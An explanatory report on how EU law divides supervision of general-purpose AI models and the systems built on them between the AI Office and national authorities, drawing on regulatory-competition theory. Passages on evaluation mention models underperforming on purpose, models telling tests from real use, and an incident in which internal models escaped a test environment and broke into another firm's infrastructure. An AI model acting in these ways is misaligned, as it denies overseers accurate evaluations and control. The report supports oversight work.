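# Centralised versus national oversight of general-purpose AI models

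## General-purpose AI models and the levels of government that could supervise them

A general-purpose AI model, such as the model behind a chatbot, can perform many different tasks, and firms can build it into many products. In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office supervises these models, while authorities in the 27 member states supervise most of the products that use them. The EU divides similar work differently for medicines, banks and personal data. In the United States, states such as Illinois have written their own rules for frontier models, the most capable models at any given time. Which arrangement suits frontier models depends a good deal on what they are and what it takes to examine one.

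### Models, systems and providers

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes how developers make a general-purpose AI model. In pre-training, the developer trains the model on enormous quantities of text, images or audio for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the model learns patterns that carry over to new material. In post-training, the developer refines the model for particular uses. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which helps explain why so few firms do it.

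An AI system is a product or service that uses a model. Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5 as an example of a model. ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

EU law turns this engineering distinction into a legal one. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the definitions in the AI Act (the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence), defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can go into many different systems. An AI system is a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Systems can be quite narrow. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples including software that sorts job applicants' CVs, credit scoring and AI used in robot-assisted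 surgery. AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, usually count as systems too, even though most contain a general-purpose model.

The provider is the firm that develops a model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. OpenAI is the provider of both GPT-5 and ChatGPT. A software company that builds a tool for hospitals on top of GPT-5 is normally the provider of only the tool. The European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises guidelines under which a company that adapts someone else's model becomes a model provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

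The AI Act attaches extra duties to models with systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the Commission can add models below that threshold. The independent experts who led the drafting of the relevant part of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, assumed that the duties would apply to 5 to 15 firms. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they also warned that, by some estimates, hundreds of models would cross the threshold within a few years. The number of firms matters for the choice of supervisor because a single office can get to know fifteen firms well, but not hundreds.

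### What it takes to evaluate a frontier model

Evaluation means testing a model to find out what it can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards work. For the top tier, the Code lists four risks that providers must always consider: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

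If evaluators only ask a model some dangerous questions and note the answers, a poor score can mean either that the model is weak or that the testers did not try hard enough. Under the Code, evaluators should therefore get as much out of the model as a relevant attacker could, for instance by giving it tools, more computing time or further training. They also have to guard against models that underperform on purpose. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often tell a test apart from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

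This work requires scarce expertise. The Code's indicative qualifications are a doctorate or equivalent research experience, authorship of a recognised evaluation method, or three years of work in a directly relevant field. A team should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, so one that tests for help with biological weapons needs people who understand biology as well as people who understand models. The Code treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate time for the team's work on most risks and methods.

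The next requirement is enough computing power for long runs and for repeating them when something breaks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists problems that occur in practice: interface bugs that appear only after hours of testing, very low limits on how many queries an evaluator may send, and updates to the model during the evaluation that invalidate earlier results.

Supervision also depends on access to the model, which until recently only the developer could grant. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three degrees of access. With black-box access, evaluators send queries and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives evaluators a full view of the internals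 and lets them retrain the model. Outsiders mostly get black-box access, and only briefly. For example, Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, obtained Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). The episode gives a sense of how long a government may wait for a model that others are already using, but it does not test the Commission's powers under the AI Act, because ENISA is not the AI Office.

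Evaluators can answer some questions only from inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for giving outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, to staff and documents as well as models. In the first such assessment, in March 2026, one person from the evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after OpenAI's internal models had escaped their test environment and broken into the infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face. The investigators could not query the model involved. These exercises were small, but regulators have taken an interest. On 27 November 2026 the AI Office invited proposals on embedded evaluation for a workshop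 in January 2027, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* includes questions about evaluators' qualifications, access and right to publish.

All of this access is dangerous if misused. Evaluators often need a version of the model without its refusals, which a dishonest evaluator could use to plan a cyberattack. Detailed outputs can reveal trade secrets about the model's design, and a report on how to get past a safeguard can help others do the same. The Code therefore says that outside evaluators should have proper information security. Charnock and colleagues think that technical and legal safeguards can probably contain these risks. They may be right for a handful of evaluators, but each additional institution with deep access is another place from which sensitive material can leak.

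### One release, every member state

A provider places a model on the EU market once. The European Commission interprets this as the moment the model first becomes available anywhere in the Union, whether through a programming interface, a download, a cloud service or an app. Unless the provider blocks a country, developers in every member state can start using the model at the same time. If the provider publishes the model's parameters for download, nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded.

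One state's decision about a general-purpose AI model has large spillovers, meaning that it helps or harms other states. If a national authority finds a serious flaw and the provider fixes it, everyone benefits, including states that spent nothing on testing. A flaw that the authority misses leaves everyone exposed.

Separate national evaluations look wasteful. Suppose each of the 27 member states tested a new model for the 20 business days in the Code. If they took turns, the tests would take 540 business days, more than two years, and the provider would have replaced the model by then. Testing at the same time would require 27 qualified teams, and the provider would have to give each team privileged access. A realistic arrangement would do the main evaluation once, and the disagreement is over who does it and whom the result binds.

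Some national differences still remain. Bengio and colleagues note that current systems do worse in languages rare in their training data. A safeguard that works in English might fail in Estonian, and an evaluator in Estonia is better able to notice. The products built on a model and their users also vary by country.

### Subsidiarity

In a multi-level system, several levels of government hold powers over the same territory. Federal states are the classic case, and the EU, though not a state, works in a similar way. The EU chooses between levels mainly by the principle of subsidiarity, which favours the lower level unless the higher one can do the job better.

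The European Parliament's *The principle of subsidiarity* sets out three conditions for the Union to act: the matter must lie outside the Union's exclusive competence (the powers it holds alone), the member states must be unable to achieve the aim sufficiently by themselves, and the Union must be able to do better because of the scale or effects of the action. The Union shares power over the internal market with the member states, so the conditions apply there.

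On frontier models the second and third conditions seem easy to meet, given the spillovers and the cost of good evaluators. But the test gives limited guidance, because it concerns whether the Union should act at all and the courts have applied it leniently. A 2021 European Parliament working paper found that the Court of Justice had never struck down a measure for breaching it. Union action also does not require Union officials to do the work, and the level of government that applies a law is often not the one that wrote it. In a resolution of the same year, the Parliament put the share of EU legislation that local and regional authorities implement and use at about 70%.

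### Four tasks that can sit at different levels

Supervision covers at least four jobs: writing the rules, evaluating the model, deciding what the findings mean for the provider, and enforcing that decision. A union can assign each job to a different level of government. For example, it could set common rules and make decisions centrally, but leave evaluation to national laboratories and enforcement to national inspectors.

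The AI Act separates some of these jobs even where it gives them to one body. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, lists the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which it has been able to use since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents under Article 91, run its own evaluations under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93. A legislature could in principle have given the evaluation power to a network of national institutes and left the power to request corrective measures with the Commission.

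The division between evaluating and deciding is the least clear of these. Martino Lena argues that safety testing involves choices about what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that providers now make many of these choices without having to disclose them. The argument also applies to public evaluators. An authority that receives someone else's finished assessment also receives the judgements in it, and needs some expertise of its own to spot them. A central body that bases its decisions on national evaluations therefore still needs technical staff.

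### Four designs

The oversight designs that matter most for frontier models can all use common rules, but they differ in who examines the model and who decides.

| Design | Who evaluates | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single central supervisor | The central body's own staff, or experts it hires | The central body | The AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models for the whole EU. |
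| Home-state supervision | The state where the firm has its main establishment | The same state, for the whole market | Ireland's data protection authority leads the supervision of Meta, which has its European headquarters in Dublin. |
| Mutual recognition of national approvals | The first state to assess the product | That state; the others must accept its approval, with narrow exceptions | A company whose medicine one member state has approved can ask other states to recognise the approval. |
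| Network with a central decision | National experts who follow a common procedure | The central body | National experts assess a new medicine through the European Medicines Agency, and the Commission authorises it for the whole EU. |

Home-state supervision and mutual recognition both let one national authority act for all the others, which keeps costs low if that authority is good. They also give firms a reason to choose the authority they expect to be fastest, cheapest or most lenient, a practice known as forum shopping. This is easier under mutual recognition, where a firm may only have to apply to a different national authority, than under home-state supervision, where it has to move its main establishment.

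A central supervisor removes that choice, and so does a network if the centre picks the assessors. The network draws on experts who stay in their national posts, so it depends on national authorities having them. That is a reasonable assumption for medicines but much less certain for frontier AI. In their statement, published by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs described the market for top talent interested in government work as "extremely tight".

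### Scattered and concentrated expertise

If 27 national authorities compete for a small pool of specialists, each may end up with two or three good people and none with a team that can test a frontier model properly. Supervisors then cannot check what firms tell them, and a flaw that one country finds may not reach the others in time.

Putting the specialists in one office solves that problem, but a single team tends to settle on one set of methods. Anything it misses is missed for every member state, and other authorities may lack the skill to notice. A company or government that wants a lenient decision also has only one office to pressure. Charnock and colleagues observe that outside reviewers can expose a developer's blind spots because they bring different expertise and methods. The same reasoning seems to apply to regulators.

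A union of states has to decide which tasks to centralise and which to leave to its members. The division should ensure that at least one team is skilled enough to examine a frontier model and that someone else is skilled enough to find that team's mistakes.

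## How EU law divides supervision between the Commission and the member states

The AI Act makes the Commission solely responsible for supervising general-purpose AI models. National market surveillance authorities, which check products already on the market, supervise most AI systems, but the Commission alone supervises some, mainly those that a developer builds on its own model. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed which systems the Commission supervises alone. The change has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

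### Models

The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the current text. Article 88 gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to supervise and enforce the chapter on general-purpose models, and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. Because the AI Office is part of the Commission, one institution investigates, decides and fines. A national authority that suspects a fault in a model cannot open its own case. It can ask the Commission to use its powers when the authority needs that help for its own tasks, but Article 88 sets no deadline for a reply.

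EU law presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is easy to apply because nobody has to examine the model. But training compute is a weak indicator of what a model can do, and a dangerous model could fall below the threshold.

The scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The alert must set out the facts and the reasons. The Commission may then use its powers after informing the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The panel cannot test a model on its own authority, but it can ask the Commission to demand information from the provider. Companies that build on a model can also complain to the AI Office under Article 89. The Commission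 decides whether to follow up an alert or a complaint.

An investigation would normally begin with a request for documents. Under Article 91, the Commission can request the records a provider must keep and anything else it needs to judge compliance. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, after consulting the Board. It can also do so to investigate systemic risk, even if the provider's paperwork is complete. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing and demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. On paper, that goes well beyond the black-box access that outside evaluators usually get.

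Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider meet the duties that apply to all general-purpose models, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can request risk-reducing measures only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at Union level. If the AI Office could not carry out a convincing evaluation, the Commission would lose one of its main remedies, even if the provider's documents were very worrying. Oddly, the article sets no such condition for withdrawal, which is a harsher measure, although any request must be necessary and appropriate.

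A provider can also offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and close the case. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to EU competition law, where companies can end an investigation by promising to change their behaviour, without a formal finding against them.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, withholds information, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a requested measure. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. Article 101 sets only one maximum, although Christoph also mentions a lower one of 1% for refusing information or access. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.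 Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Systems under national supervision

For most systems, a national authority acts first. Article 79 requires it to evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk. If the system breaks the rules, the authority orders the company to fix or withdraw it, normally within 15 working days. If the company does not comply, the authority can ban the system from its national market, and it must then notify the Commission and the other member states.

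The other states and the Commission have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice that the Act prohibits. If nobody objects, the ban counts as justified and the other authorities must restrict the system too. If someone objects, the Commission decides under Article 81, within six months of the original notification (60 days for prohibited practices). If it upholds the ban, every state must restrict the system. Otherwise, the first state must lift its ban.

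Member states recognise one another's bans rather than one another's approvals, the reverse of mutual recognition. A provider gains little from finding one lenient authority, since a stricter authority elsewhere can start a process that ends in a ban across the Union. This protection depends on at least one authority having the skill and the will to investigate.

### Systems under the AI Office

The new Article 75(1) gives the AI Office sole authority over two groups of AI systems. The first group covers systems built on a general-purpose model where the same provider, or companies in the same undertaking (roughly, the same corporate group), developed both the model and the system. The second covers systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission has designated these platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law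 on online platforms, because they reach at least 45 million users a month in the EU.

The European Parliament and Council left four kinds of system with national authorities even where the same company developed the model:

- systems related to products that EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, toys, lifts and machinery;
- systems used in critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply;
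- systems "provided by" law enforcement authorities, border management authorities and financial institutions, insofar as they fall under Article 74(6);
- systems used in the administration of justice.

The third exception is badly drafted. It cites Article 74(6), which concerns financial institutions, but the Act deals with the supervision of police and border authorities in Article 74(8). On a strict reading, the exception would not cover the police. The legislature probably did not intend that. Recital 31 in the signed text of the same law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), explains the exceptions mainly by the existence of specialised supervisors in certain sectors. A court may still have to decide whether the exception covers the police. The four exceptions also apply only to the same-developer group, so on the article's wording the AI Office supervises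 a system inside a very large platform whatever the system's purpose.

The AI Office has exclusive competence over the providers of these systems. This competence covers deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work, only if they are also the provider or belong to the same undertaking as the provider. National authorities supervise all other deployers. For example, if a recruitment agency uses a model developer's CV-sorting tool, the AI Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the agency.

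The argument for this arrangement is that the AI Office already knows the model, so it can examine a closely related product without starting again. The same reasoning would apply to any product built on the model, but the law does not go that far. Germany objected that the draft law would "arbitrarily" change the supervisor according to who developed the model, regardless of the system's risk. Its objection appears in the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a working paper that collects comments from 21 governments on the draft.

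The German point is fair. If a start-up builds a CV-sorting tool on a large developer's model, and the developer sells a nearly identical tool of its own, a national authority supervises the start-up's tool and the AI Office supervises the developer's. If the developer then buys the start-up, supervision of the start-up's tool moves to the AI Office, although the software has not changed. The rule is at least fairly easy to apply, since ownership is usually simpler to establish than risk.

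Articles 75a to 75d set out the AI Office's powers over these systems. It can demand information, order a company to give access to a system and explain it, enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It can make a company's commitments binding, as with models, and must publish those commitments and its findings of non-compliance. Fines can reach 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million for a prohibited practice, and 3% or €15 million for most other breaches, whichever is higher. A developer therefore risks a larger fine for its chatbot than for the model inside it. The AI Office can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate.

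Some of the rules that the AI Office will enforce do not yet apply. The duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For now, the AI Office's work on systems mainly concerns transparency duties and prohibited practices. A new prohibition on systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent applies from 2 December 2026.

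### What member states can still do

A national authority that suspects a breach by a company under the AI Office's supervision can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The request must name the company, describe the facts, identify the provisions at issue and explain the suspicion. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and, within four months, tell the authority either that it intends to use its powers or why it will not. If the AI Office opens a case, it must keep the authority informed of major developments.

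Four months is a long time for a product with millions of users. If a request is refused, the national authority receives an explanation but no right to act itself. A state can object to another state's ban and make the Commission decide, but it has no equivalent right to object to a decision of the AI Office.

National authorities must cooperate with the AI Office and assist its inspections on their territory. If a company obstructs an inspection, the national authority must support the AI Office, calling the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission to enter premises, the AI Office must apply for it. The judge can check that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but cannot question whether the inspection is necessary. Only the Court of Justice can review the legality of the AI Office's decision.

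The AI Office can ask a national authority to carry out an investigation on its behalf, and it can borrow national experts if their employer agrees. It must give the relevant national authorities the findings of these experts and of outside auditors. These provisions would allow something like a network, with national specialists working on the Office's cases. However, the Office chooses when to use these provisions, and it is not required to have a second team check its work.

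Before the AI Office bans, restricts, withdraws or recalls a system, it must notify the market surveillance authority of each market concerned. It must also consult other authorities "where appropriate". The notice gives a country time to warn that, for example, its hospitals or schools depend on the system, but no power to veto the decision.

Providers of high-risk systems in this group report serious incidents to the AI Office, which passes the information to the member state where the provider or its legal representative is situated. Portugal had asked how the AI Office would coordinate with national authorities when an incident happens in a particular country. The final provision does not name the country where the incident happened as a recipient. If a system causes harm in Lisbon and its provider has its European base in Dublin, the AI Office must inform the Irish authority, while the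 Portuguese authority depends on general duties of cooperation to learn of the incident.

### One model and the products built on it

Suppose a firm in Paris develops a model with systemic risk and releases its own chatbot. A bank in Madrid wants to use the model to score loan applicants, a manufacturer in Munich puts it into a medical device, and a police force in Vienna uses it to search case files. Which authority supervises each product depends on what the product does and who built it.

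| Product | Who built the product | Who supervises the builder | Who supervises the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The Paris firm | AI Office | Not applicable |
| Chatbot | The Paris firm | AI Office | National authorities, for organisations that use it in their work |
| Credit scorer | The bank | National financial supervisor | The same supervisor |
| Credit scorer | The Paris firm, which sells it to the bank | AI Office, on the wording of the law | National financial supervisor |
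| Medical device | The Munich manufacturer or the Paris firm | National authority | National authority |
| Police search tool | The police or an outside software company | National authority | National authority |
| Police search tool | The Paris firm, which sells it to the police | AI Office, on the wording of the law | National authority |

The outcomes in the two rows on tools that the Paris firm sells depend on the words "provided by". The exception covers systems that a bank or police force provides, but in these rows the bank and the police force are only customers. Ireland had asked about a nearly identical case, a credit scorer from a company that also developed the underlying model, because financial supervisors are already responsible for high-risk AI in their sector. Under the final text, the exception clearly applies if the bank provides the scorer, but two authorities share the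 case if the model developer provides it.

The Commission and national authorities have to refer cases to each other when the cause of a problem falls outside their own powers. If the bank's own scorer rejects too many applicants with foreign-sounding names, for example, the financial supervisor can examine the bank's data and design, look at how staff use the scores, and order the bank to stop using the scorer. But if the bias comes from the model, the supervisor cannot order the Paris firm to correct it and has to ask the Commission to use its powers under Article 88. If the supervisor only lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information under Article 75(3).

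The medical device raises a similar problem if the firm updates the model and the device begins to give different advice. The national authority is likely to hear about the change first, from hospitals or the manufacturer, but only the AI Office can make the firm open the model for examination. The two authorities therefore need each other's evidence quickly.

The police tool presents the opposite problem. If the Paris firm sold it, the AI Office supervises the firm, but the records that would show how well the tool works are in police files in Vienna. The law requires the relevant national authority to help whenever the AI Office needs access to a public body's data or AI system. The AI Office may therefore have the technical skill to assess the tool but still depend on Austrian officials for the evidence.

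A serious flaw in a model could affect all the products built on it. The AI Office must inform the Board of its measures against a model provider, so governments should learn about the case. But the financial, medical and police authorities would each have to decide what to do about the products they supervise, and they might reach different conclusions.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Commission gained a second ground for supervising ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, when it designated the chatbot as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to come under the Act, according to Schumacher (2026), in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*. OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation, according to Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*.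 Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* puts the total of designated platforms and search engines at 28.

OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. These include assessing and reducing systemic risks from the service, such as the spread of illegal content. "Systemic risk" here concerns the service and its effects on users and society, whereas in the AI Act it concerns the abilities of an advanced model.

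The designation has little effect under the AI Act because OpenAI develops both ChatGPT and the models behind it, so the AI Office was already responsible. The platform rule matters more when a social network or search engine builds in another company's model, because the same-developer rule would not cover that system.

The designation means that the Commission now supervises ChatGPT under two laws. Recital 32 of the European Parliament and Council's text makes the Digital Services Act's risk assessments and audits the first point of entry for assessing such a system. Under the same recital, the authorities need the company's consent to use information from a case under one law to enforce the other. This limits what centralisation achieves, because two teams within the Commission may study the same chatbot without being able to use each other's evidence freely.

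### What governments wanted in 2026

The comments in the Council of the European Union's working paper date from February and early March 2026, about four months before the final law. The law has more exceptions than the earlier draft and requires the AI Office to give reasoned answers to requests from national authorities. It does not let those authorities overrule the AI Office or act in its place.

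Austria, the most outspoken opponent, argued that independent national authorities had to supervise AI in policing, migration, asylum, border control and the courts, because supervisors see sensitive data and could interfere with the institutions they inspect. It believed an EU authority could not do this, especially one that "cannot by any stretch be construed to be independent from political functions". Austria also wanted enforcement of the Act's prohibitions to stay at national level, and the AI Office to meet the same requirements on independence and resources as national authorities.

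The final law partly addresses Austria's warning that police and border authorities might well develop both a general-purpose model and the systems built on it, which would have put them directly under the AI Office. The exception for systems "provided by" such authorities seems written for that situation. It does not cover tools they buy from a model developer, and it does not mention asylum authorities. The AI Office also enforces the prohibitions for the systems it supervises. A new clause requires the AI Office to have adequate resources, but the articles on its powers do not apply to it the independence requirements that national authorities must meet.

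The Netherlands had similar worries about national powers. Finland, which said it was studying the issue itself, reported that the Dutch had "voiced concerns" about exclusive central supervision of AI in law enforcement and the courts. In their own comments, the Dutch warned that the AI Office might inspect government premises and might lack expertise in the field concerned. They asked that its competence at least be limited to providers, and suggested excluding several sensitive areas.

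The legislature largely accepted the Dutch argument about deployers of AI. The AI Office supervises them only when they belong to the same undertaking as the provider, so public bodies that use someone else's system stay under national supervision. The legislature has not addressed another Dutch warning. If the AI Office chooses not to pursue a case, the national authority cannot step in, even if it suspects a breach. The duty to give reasons within four months reveals such cases but does not let the national authority act on them.

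Spain accepted the general division of powers but objected to the Commission's role in certifying some high-risk systems. These systems need an outside assessment before they go on sale. The draft made the Commission responsible for the assessments and said that it "may entrust" them to notified bodies, the organisations that member states authorise to test products. Spain feared that the Commission would lose its independence as a supervisor if it also certified the systems. A supervisor has a reason to overlook faults in a product it has approved. Spain wanted the Commission to meet the same requirements as other certifiers, under scrutiny from national experts, but did not treat this demand as non-negotiable.

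In the final text, the Commission "shall entrust" the assessments to notified bodies. This small change of wording largely answers the Spanish objection, because the Commission no longer does the testing. The separation is still incomplete, because the notified body acts on the Commission's behalf and the Commission can withdraw the task if it finds the work inadequate. Spain also wanted a safeguard for national authorities that have to enforce an AI Office decision they disagree with, but the new articles contain none.

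Sweden's main concern was that large requests from the AI Office could keep national inspectors from their own work. It also did not want the AI Office to require them to go beyond their legal powers, and it asked for a right to refuse. EU rules on product inspections already let an authority turn down certain requests if they would seriously impair its own tasks. The final text limits national help to what is necessary, keeps it within national procedures, and requires the AI Office to get an authority's agreement before borrowing its staff, but it contains no general right to refuse. A central investigation could therefore occupy a small authority's few AI specialists for weeks.

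Ireland, which hosts the European headquarters of several large technology firms, defended the role of the home state (the state where a company is established). It proposed that the AI Office should act on systems in very large platforms only if the home state had not already acted on the same infringement. It argued that the draft would undermine the country-of-origin principle, supervision by the home state, well beyond AI. Under the final law, the home state receives incident reports, copies of information requests and advance notice of inspections, but it cannot keep a case by acting first.

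Estonia went further and questioned whether exclusive competence was compatible with subsidiarity. It asked why national authorities would be insufficient and proposed limiting the AI Office to cases with cross-border aspects. The legislature did not adopt this limit, which might have changed little, since a chatbot available in every member state almost always has cross-border aspects. The objection is stronger for a specialised tool that a model developer sells in only one country. The effects on other countries are then small and local knowledge matters more, but the AI Office is still the developer's only supervisor.

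Ireland had also urged the EU to find out whether the division of powers under the Digital Services Act worked before centralising further. The legislature instead centralised first and scheduled reviews for later. The Commission must assess by 2 August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. By 2 August 2029, it must report on the structure of enforcement and on whether the EU needs a separate agency.

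## What theories of regulatory competition predict

Economists and legal scholars have long asked Estonia's question of why national authorities would be insufficient. Governments that share a market may adjust their rules or enforcement to attract or keep firms, residents or fees, which economists call regulatory competition. Some scholars expect this to give people the government they want. Others expect it to weaken protections or, in some markets, to strengthen them. These theories were developed for suburbs, companies, cars and banks, so each is useful for AI models only if its assumptions hold for them.

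### Choosing a government by moving

People can enjoy public goods whether or not they pay for them, so they have a reason to understate how much they want them and hope others will pay the tax. A government therefore cannot learn what its citizens want just by asking. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, argued that people reveal which local services they want when they move. A family with children may choose a suburb that spends a lot on schools, while someone else chooses one with a municipal golf course. If there are enough suburbs, the result comes close to that of a market.

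Tiebout's argument rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that residents move freely, know what each community offers, have many communities to choose from and do not depend on a local job. It also assumes that one community's services neither help nor harm another community, and that each community has an ideal size, at which services cost least per resident. Communities below that size try to attract people, and those above it try to lose them. *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures* (Bewley, 1981) showed that a rigorous version of the theory works only if local public goods are "essentially private". Under more general assumptions, the system may have no equilibrium, or an inefficient one.

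Most of Tiebout's assumptions fail for frontier models. A person in Lisbon can use a different model without moving to Helsinki, and moving would not protect anyone from a cyberattack that a badly tested model made possible. Tiebout also assumes that each community has an optimal size, and gives the example of a town whose 500-yard beach suits 13,000 people and would be too crowded with more. But a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons costs the same whether it protects one million people or 450 million, so the cost per person keeps falling as the population grows to the size of the whole Union and beyond.

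Tiebout knew that spillovers were a problem. A town benefits when its neighbour sprays trees against Dutch elm disease and suffers when its neighbour has poor policing. Where such effects are large, he thought "some form of integration" might be the answer. But he warned that economics alone cannot justify a merger that leaves one community with less of a service than before. A town could fairly object, for example, if a metropolitan police force gave it less protection than its old local force had. Estonia could make the same objection to a central office that tested safeguards thoroughly in English but barely in Estonian.

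*The Tiebout Model at Fifty* (Fischel, 2006) honours the economist Wallace Oates for bringing Tiebout's idea into public economics. In 1972, Oates gave the case for decentralisation its standard form, the decentralisation theorem, which compares local choice with a central government that provides the same level of a service everywhere. If central provision is no cheaper and there are no spillovers, local choice is at least as good, because each place can have the level that suits it.

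A union can also use the two conditions to decide when to centralise. Evaluating a frontier model once is much cheaper than evaluating it 27 times, and the spillovers are large, so the theorem does not support national evaluation. It does support national supervision of, for example, a tool that one country's municipalities use to allocate housing, since few people abroad are affected and countries may want different safeguards. The AI Act divides the work roughly this way. The theorem counts against the Act's exception for developers' own products, under which the AI Office supervises such a tool if the same company made the model.

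### The spillover problem in numbers

Suppose that enforcement against a faulty model would prevent harm *H* across the Union. A share *s* of that harm would fall on the state that has to act, and enforcement would cost that state *c*. If the state considers only its own gains and losses, it enforces when

*sH* > *c*.

Suppose *H* is €100 million, *s* is 1% and *c* is €3 million. The state would spend €3 million to prevent €1 million of harm at home, so it declines, although the Union as a whole would have gained €97 million. A share of 1% is realistic for a small state that hosts large companies. Ireland, for example, has a little over 1% of the EU's population. Officials can decline without being corrupt or incompetent, because declining is best for their own taxpayers.

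The cost *c* has two parts. One is the investigation itself, *a*, which pays for staff, computing power and lawyers. The other, *m*, is the jobs and tax revenue that the state expects to lose if the company moves away. The state may also value its reputation as a good supervisor, at *r*. It then enforces when

*sH* + *r* > *a* + *m*.

| Case | Gain to the state (*sH* + *r*) | Cost to the state (*a* + *m*) | Does it enforce? |
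|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 3 | No |
| The state values its reputation at 2.5 | 3.5 | 3 | Yes |
| The firm cannot move, and fear of losing it made up 2.5 of the cost | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| The firm cannot move, and fear of losing it made up 1 of the cost | 1 | 2 | No |
| The state bears 20% of the harm | 20 | 3 | Yes |

Reputation changes the decision if its value to the state, *r*, is more than 2. This is plausible for an authority that wants other governments to respect it or fears blame after a disaster. But a state may prefer to be known as an easy place to do business, in which case *r* is negative. Reputation also depends on what outsiders can see, and they can't see flaws that the authority never looked for.

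Preventing firms from relocating improves enforcement only if fear of losing them was the main obstacle. Investigating frontier models is expensive, so a small state might decline to do it even if no company could leave. Enforcement can therefore be weak without governments competing for firms.

A central body, by contrast, would spend 3 to prevent harm of 100. If the states shared the cost by population, a state with 1% of the people would pay 0.03 and gain 1. Twenty-seven separate investigations would cost 81, so if they all found the same flaw, the Union's net gain would be only 19.

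These figures assume that an investigation always finds the flaw. If a team finds it only 80% of the time, one team prevents expected harm of 80 for a cost of 3. A second, independent team would catch 80% of what the first missed, preventing a further 16 of expected harm for another 3. A third would prevent 3.2, barely more than it costs, and a fourth 0.64. With these invented numbers, the Union would want two or three teams. The second team is worth paying for only if it works differently from the first, because teams with the same methods tend to miss the same flaws. A state with 1% of the population would not pay for the second team alone, because its share of the extra benefit is 0.16.

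### Delaware and the race to the bottom

In the United States, a company can incorporate in any state, regardless of where it does business, and that state's law governs relations between its managers and shareholders. Many large companies choose Delaware. In 1974 William Cary, a former chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, argued that Delaware depended on the fees these companies paid and therefore wrote its law to please managers at the expense of shareholders. He argued that other states would have to follow or lose incorporations, a process that became known as a race to the bottom. Cary wanted Congress to set federal standards.

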